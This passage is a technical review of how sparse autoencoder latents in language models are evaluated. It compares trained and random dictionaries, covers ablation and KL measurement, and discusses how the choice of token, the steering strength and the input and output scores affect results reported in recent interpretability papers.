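The soft-frozen decoder is the version that best matched trained SAEs on causal editing and reconstruction, so it matters how far its directions can move. An angle with a cosine of 0.8 is about 37 degrees. Suppose a latent starts in direction d and a feature of the network has direction f, at right angles to d. The latent can turn to

0.8d + 0.6f

which has length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with the feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. A similarity of 0.6 is therefore far beyond chance.

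The dictionary also contains many starting directions. Among 74,000 random directions, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.09 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the similarity to about 0.67. A latent in the new direction could by itself reconstruct 0.67² ≈ 45% of the feature's squared length.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the allowed range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so a soft-frozen latent almost certainly can't point exactly along a given feature. But the calculation doesn't count partial alignment, and every feature has latents that can turn a long way towards it. A latent with a similarity of 0.67 would fail their own synthetic tests, which required more than 0.8, but it is still a learned direction in any ordinary sense.

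They also tried tighter limits. The table adds the largest angle a latent can turn from its starting direction and the similarity it can reach with a feature at right angles to that direction. It also includes a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random starting directions.

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest turn | Reachable similarity | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
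| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fully trained) | Any | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that sparse probing and causal editing barely change between 0.80 and 0.95. But in the last two rows, allowing each direction to turn 18 degrees raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and causal editing from 0.56 to 0.68. Small turns can have a large combined effect because many latents are active together. If 160 equally active latents all turn 18 degrees towards the same direction, their contributions along it add up to 160 × 0.31 ≈ 50. Their random parts mostly cancel, leaving a vector of length about √160 × 0.95 ≈ 12. A dictionary can therefore represent a direction even if none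 of its latents points close to it.

This supports part of Korznikov and colleagues' case. People who use SAEs usually label and steer latents one at a time, which makes sense only if individual latents correspond to features. A soft-frozen dictionary can edit facts as well as a trained one, even though its directions are at best partly aligned with any feature. A good causal editing score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's individual latents correspond to features. The soft-frozen versions also did no better on sparse probing than the fully frozen one, which again suggests that sparse probing scores are weak evidence about directions.

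Ordinary SAEs may rely on the same kind of small adjustment early in training. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to where they had started, and was 0.86 at the end. Korznikov and colleagues call this "lazy training" and present it as a hypothesis.

### From faulting the dictionaries to faulting the scores

Korznikov and colleagues ended the abstract of their paper's first version by saying that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised version, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they say instead that current metrics aren't enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Heap and colleagues made a similar change, stating in their revised paper that SAEs may capture much in trained models that random models lack.

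The later conclusions fit the evidence better. Equal scores for trained and random versions can mean that training added nothing, or that the score doesn't measure what it added. Token entropy shows that the second explanation applies to at least some of the Pythia results.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three restricted versions alongside it, use several random starting points, and compare the gap on each score separately. A comparison of trained and random SAEs for CLIP suggests that looking at examples won't always distinguish the two. In two of the four layers examined, some latents from trained SAEs showed clearer concepts, but in the other two, many were ambiguous.

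## Switching off and amplifying sparse autoencoder features

Most of the scores that random networks and random dictionaries did well on depend only on what activates a latent. Researchers can test how a latent affects the model by switching it off (ablation) or amplifying it (steering), but the result depends on the token at which they change the latent and by how much they change it.

### Ablating one latent

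To ablate a latent at one token, researchers replace the model's activation vector h with

h′ = h − a × d

where a is the latent's activation on that token and d is its direction. They leave the rest of h alone, including the part that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) failed to reconstruct, so the SAE's errors don't affect the result. They then run the remaining layers on h′ and compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

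KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / p′)

where p is a token's original probability and p′ is its probability after the ablation. KL is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ablation changes these to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The KL is about 0.023.

KL doesn't show which tokens became more likely. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports that ablating a latent in Google's Gemma models made the top token more likely in 46% of measurements.

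### Why strong and frequent latents score higher

Ablating a latent changes the vector by a length equal to the latent's activation, so ablating a strongly active latent changes it more. For small edits, KL grows roughly with the square of the edit's length. The table shows three made-up latents whose directions affect the model's output equally, with KL equal to 0.001 times the squared activation.

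| Latent | Activation when it fires | Firings per million tokens | KL on one of those tokens | KL divided by activation | Total KL per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak and rare | 2 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| Strong and rare | 8 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 6.4 |
| Weak and frequent | 2 | 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 200 |

On a single token, the strong latent scores 16 times as high as the weak ones. Dividing by the length of the edit, as Noël recommends, reduces the gap to a factor of four. Dividing by the squared length would remove it here, but real effects may not keep growing with the square of the length once the edits are large.

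An average over all text ranks the frequent latent higher, since its total is about 31 times that of the strong, rare one. This average is the right number for finding out what the model's overall performance depends on. But it shows little about what a latent does when it fires, just as overall accuracy did not show the effect of removing the bed channel from an image classifier.

Frequent latents also tend to be strong. In Noël's data, the median edit length was 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth. If KL grows with the square of edit length, the frequent group would score about 17 times as high on a single token, even if the model were equally sensitive to both groups.

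### Which token to measure

A latent fires on many tokens, and its effect varies between them. Researchers usually measure this effect on the token where the latent fires most strongly. That token depends on the SAE's activations, so researchers studying nominally the same latent in two SAEs may measure its effect on different tokens.

To find out how much this matters, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from identical starting values, so that each numbered latent began as the same direction in all six. The training runs differed in details such as learning rate, number of active latents, text order, or how far the directions could move. On average, only 13.9% of latents had their strongest activation on the same token in both SAEs of a pair. Picking at random from the tokens that activated the latent in each SAE would have given 3.5% agreement. Agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the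 test text grew from 96 sequences to 1,536, because more text contains more tokens that could produce the strongest activation.

Noël then remeasured each latent, using only tokens on which it fires in all six SAEs. The table shows how much of the variation in measured effects came from differences between the SAEs on particular latents, such as latent 12 ranking above latent 13 in one SAE and below it in another.

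| Model | Latents compared | Each SAE's own tokens | Shared tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The 0.0% means the disagreement was too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the apparent difference between SAEs was a difference between tokens. The result is firmer for the larger model, Gemma 2 2B, where a second way of choosing shared tokens again gave 0.0%. The same check gave 6.3% for Gemma 3 1B.

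The comparison had to leave out latents that didn't fire on enough shared tokens. With those included, the apparent disagreement was 18.4% and 24.8%, and nobody knows how much of that would disappear if the latents were compared on shared tokens. Noël's SAEs were also trained on only 12 million tokens each, but the underlying problem affects SAEs with far more training too. Among 15 pairs of SAEs that Google released for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the two SAEs in a pair picked the same token for 30% to 48% of their matching latents. Even for latents with nearly identical directions, they agreed at most about 60% of the time.

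The choice of token matters even within a single SAE. In an earlier run on Gemma 2 2B, 67% of the variation was between different tokens for the same latent in the same SAE. A token's position in the text and the strength of the activation explained almost none of it. A latent's effect on one token is therefore a poor estimate of its effect on others, and researchers would do better to measure the effect on several tokens and report the spread.

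### Comparisons that changed direction

Noël had originally measured each SAE at its own tokens and concluded that "causal importance is not a property of the latent", but retracted the conclusion when measurements at shared tokens did not support it. Other findings from the project were statistically significant on 96 test sequences but disappeared when the test text was expanded to 384.

Normalisation reversed another comparison. Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained SAE with latents of similar frequency in an untrained dictionary. Removing a trained latent changed the output less in total, with about 0.68 times the raw KL of an untrained one, but more for the size of the edit, with 1.69 times the KL per unit of edit length. Both differences were statistically significant.

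The treatment of special tokens can matter as much. Gemma places a marker at the start of every text, and the activation vector there is unusually large and poorly reconstructed. Including that one position lowered a released SAE's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5.

Papers often leave out these details. Noël checked five that ablate single latents and found only one that identified the token, which its authors had picked by hand. Noël overlooked the details in at least one other of the five. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports averaging over every token on which the latent fires.

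### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation vector while the model generates text. They usually set the multiple relative to the latent's maximum activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a common variant, which fixes ("clamps") the latent's activation at a chosen value.

People often choose latents to steer by reading their labels, which makes sense if interpretable latents are also good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for whole SAEs in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and steering with AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it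 contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

The Kendall rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, and slightly negative among those with an L0 above 500. Each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, and the negative values weren't statistically significant.

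Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with no useful effect were obscuring the relationship. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They grouped the latents by how large this change was, tested steering with each group, and kept the best group for each SAE. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B. Some of the increase may come from keeping only the best group.

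The paper reports that the correlation with interpretability vanished after this selection, at −0.069, but that figure relates interpretability to the percentage improvement in steering score, not to the score itself. If selection raised a very interpretable SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and a less interpretable one's from 0.1 to 0.2, both would improve by 100%, but the more interpretable SAE would still score twice as high. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from better selection, but leaves open whether the selected latents steer better in more interpretable SAEs.

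### Latents that track inputs and latents that drive outputs

One reason for the weak relationship is that interpretability scores are based on what activates a latent, while steering depends on what the latent does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored each latent separately for its input and output roles. They multiplied the latent's direction by the model's final weights to find the 20 tokens it promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and then measured how likely the model was to produce a token from the list.

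A latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model continue "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

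Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. This pattern reversed in the last third, and in the layers between, both scores tended to be low. Excluding latents with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them.

Arad and colleagues then tested steering on AxBench with two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

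| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement the paper describes is relative to AxBench's published figures. Compared with the paper's own results for all latents, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Selection also drops the concepts whose latents steer badly, whereas the figure for prompting covers every concept. The experiment shows that the output score identifies latents that work, since dropping random latents made no significant difference in a similar test. But prompting still worked about twice as well as steering with the selected latents.

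#### Labels for each role

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. A good label needs both facts, which together suggest that the latent helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They tested each label by amplifying its latent and two random ones, then asking a language model which of the three sets of output matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAEs on Gemma 2's residual stream, labels based on activating text succeeded 49.2% of the time, and labels based on the tokens the latent promotes succeeded 56.5% of the time. When they tested whether a label predicted which sentences would activate the latent, labels based on activating text usually did better.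 Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two labels by hand for 100 latents. The labels were similar for 41 latents and unrelated for 13. For 23, they described different aspects of the latent, as in the war example, and for another 23 the output label was a broader version of the input label. The comparison covered only labels that had passed both tests, so unrelated labels may be more common among latents in general.

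### Predicting an effect from activations

Even when researchers choose latents for one specific behaviour, the latents whose activity tracks it most closely may not have the largest effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, using the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this edit was a quarter the size of the first. They picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

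Guo and colleagues instead use the model's gradient, which gives how fast the output changes under a tiny edit in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the planned edit predicts the effect without running the ablation. Across four models, this method correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from the correlation between activations and output. The correlation method scored below 50% because it used only the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicted no change for any latent that fires only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues counted predictions of no change as wrong.

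*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found a similar problem when steering with several latents at once. Replacing half of the top-ranked latents with random lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering.

### How strong the intervention should be

The "hair" latent had no effect on the text when amplified too little, and made the model write "hair" over and over when amplified too much. Researchers therefore usually try several strengths and keep the best. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the gradient's predictions were fairly accurate when the edit was about as large as the latent's maximum activation, but at five times that size most were off by more than half.

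Intervention strength also complicates comparisons. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (October 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed that the result can depend on what a researcher holds equal. They kept the model, the dictionary and a group of latents fixed, and computed the latents' activations in two ways, with the SAE's encoder and with a separate fitting procedure. They then copied the group's activations from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are".

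The two sets of activations produce edits of different sizes, so a fair comparison has to adjust one of them. Zhang and colleagues either gave both edits the same length or scaled one until both changed the model's output by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. The table shows results for 304 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B. The gap is the average difference between the two edits' effects, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The encoder's edit changed the model's answer on 175 of the inputs.

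| What the researchers held equal | Average gap between the effects | Switches lost, out of 175 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the edit | 0.181 | 11 |
| KL of the output | 0.021 | 0 |

The two ways of computing activations seem to differ in what they make the model do when their edits have equal length, but they look almost interchangeable when the edits have equal KL. Some of that agreement is built in, because matching KL uses the same output that the comparison then tests. Matching KL also doesn't always give the closest agreement. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the edit's length separately at each token left a gap of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching KL.

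Zhang and colleagues warn that agreement with the encoder doesn't show that either set of activations faithfully describes the model. Their result concerns swaps of several latents at once, but researchers comparing single ablations must also choose whether and how to control for the size of the edit. Raw KL doesn't control for it, and dividing KL by the edit's length is only one way to do so.

### Zero as an unusual value

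Ablation can put a model into a state that it never reaches on its own. This is less of a concern for latents than for neurons, because most latents are at zero most of the time. But zero may still be unusual in context. If a latent always fires in French text, ablating it there removes one sign of French and leaves all the others. Some of the effect may come from this unusual combination.

A common alternative to setting a latent to zero is to set it to its average activation. For a latent that fires at 8 on one token in 10,000, the average over all text is 0.0008, so the two methods are nearly the same. They can differ completely for dense latents. If a latent is always active at 5, replacing it with its average changes nothing, while setting it to zero may do a lot of damage. Both results are correct, because the latent carries no information about the input but later layers may depend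 on it as a constant.

Steering moves activations further from their normal values, since it often increases them beyond anything that text would produce. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the model's activations varied across their prompts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time. Activations from 11 prompts can vary in at most ten directions out of thousands, so almost any edit would lie mostly outside them.

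### When other latents compensate

As with units in image classifiers, ablating a latent may have little effect because other latents carry the same information. With SAEs, the amount of duplication may also depend on how researchers trained the dictionary.

Cho and colleagues studied latents whose direction closely matches a single token, for which it is clear what ablation should do. They ablated these latents, measured the change in the token's logit, and compared it with the change from ablating other latents that fire about as strongly. The token's logit fell significantly more than in these controls in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of a model with one set of SAEs.

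Cho and colleagues also read the token's rank directly from the edited activation vector. In two models with LlamaScope SAEs, 96–98% of the ablations left the token at no more than about twice its original rank. For most of the Gemma SAEs, the figure was 62–71%. They take this to mean that other LlamaScope latents hold the same information as the ablated one. But the LlamaScope SAEs belong to different models from the Gemma SAEs, which could also explain the gap. A fairer comparison is between two families of SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, where the figures were 91% and 68%. Even this doesn't prove that other latents compensate, because a token also keeps its rank if the ablated latent contributed little to it.

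Noël tested a related possibility, that latents with nearly identical directions can stand in for each other, so ablating either one should do little. In a released Gemma SAE, ablating latents with a close neighbour had slightly larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.22. This measure showed no sign of compensation, though other differences between the latents could be hiding some.

### Importance without a correct label

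In Noël's experiments, the latent with the largest effect made the model more likely to write the letter "k", and its effect was 12 times that of the next latent. More generally, latents whose directions feed straight into the model's output tended to have larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.375 in a released SAE. Ranking latents by KL therefore somewhat favors those that act directly on the next token over those that later layers process.

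KL measures a latent's importance, and only for a particular edit at a particular token. The calculation doesn't use the latent's label. Suppose a latent is labelled "French", and ablating it lowers the probability that the next word is French from 0.8 to 0.6. If the relative probabilities within the French words and within the other words stay the same, the KL is about 0.09. If ablating the latent instead lowered the probability of a full stop from 0.8 to 0.6, and the relative probabilities of the other tokens stayed the same, the KL would also be about 0.09, even though the label would be wrong about what the latent does.

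To test the label, a researcher has to use it to predict what will change. Cho and colleagues did this by measuring the logit of one specific token, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did it by matching labels to steered text. RAVEL applies a similar idea to facts, but without labels. These tests are closer to measuring interpretability, because a latent with a large effect still fails if the effect differs from the prediction.

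A latent can also have an accurate label and almost no direct effect on the output. The "primary" latent in layer 8 is useless for steering, but it fires reliably on the word "primary", and later layers may use that information in ways that a single neutral prompt doesn't reveal. Its low output score is a good reason not to steer with it, but "primary" is still an accurate description of what activates it.
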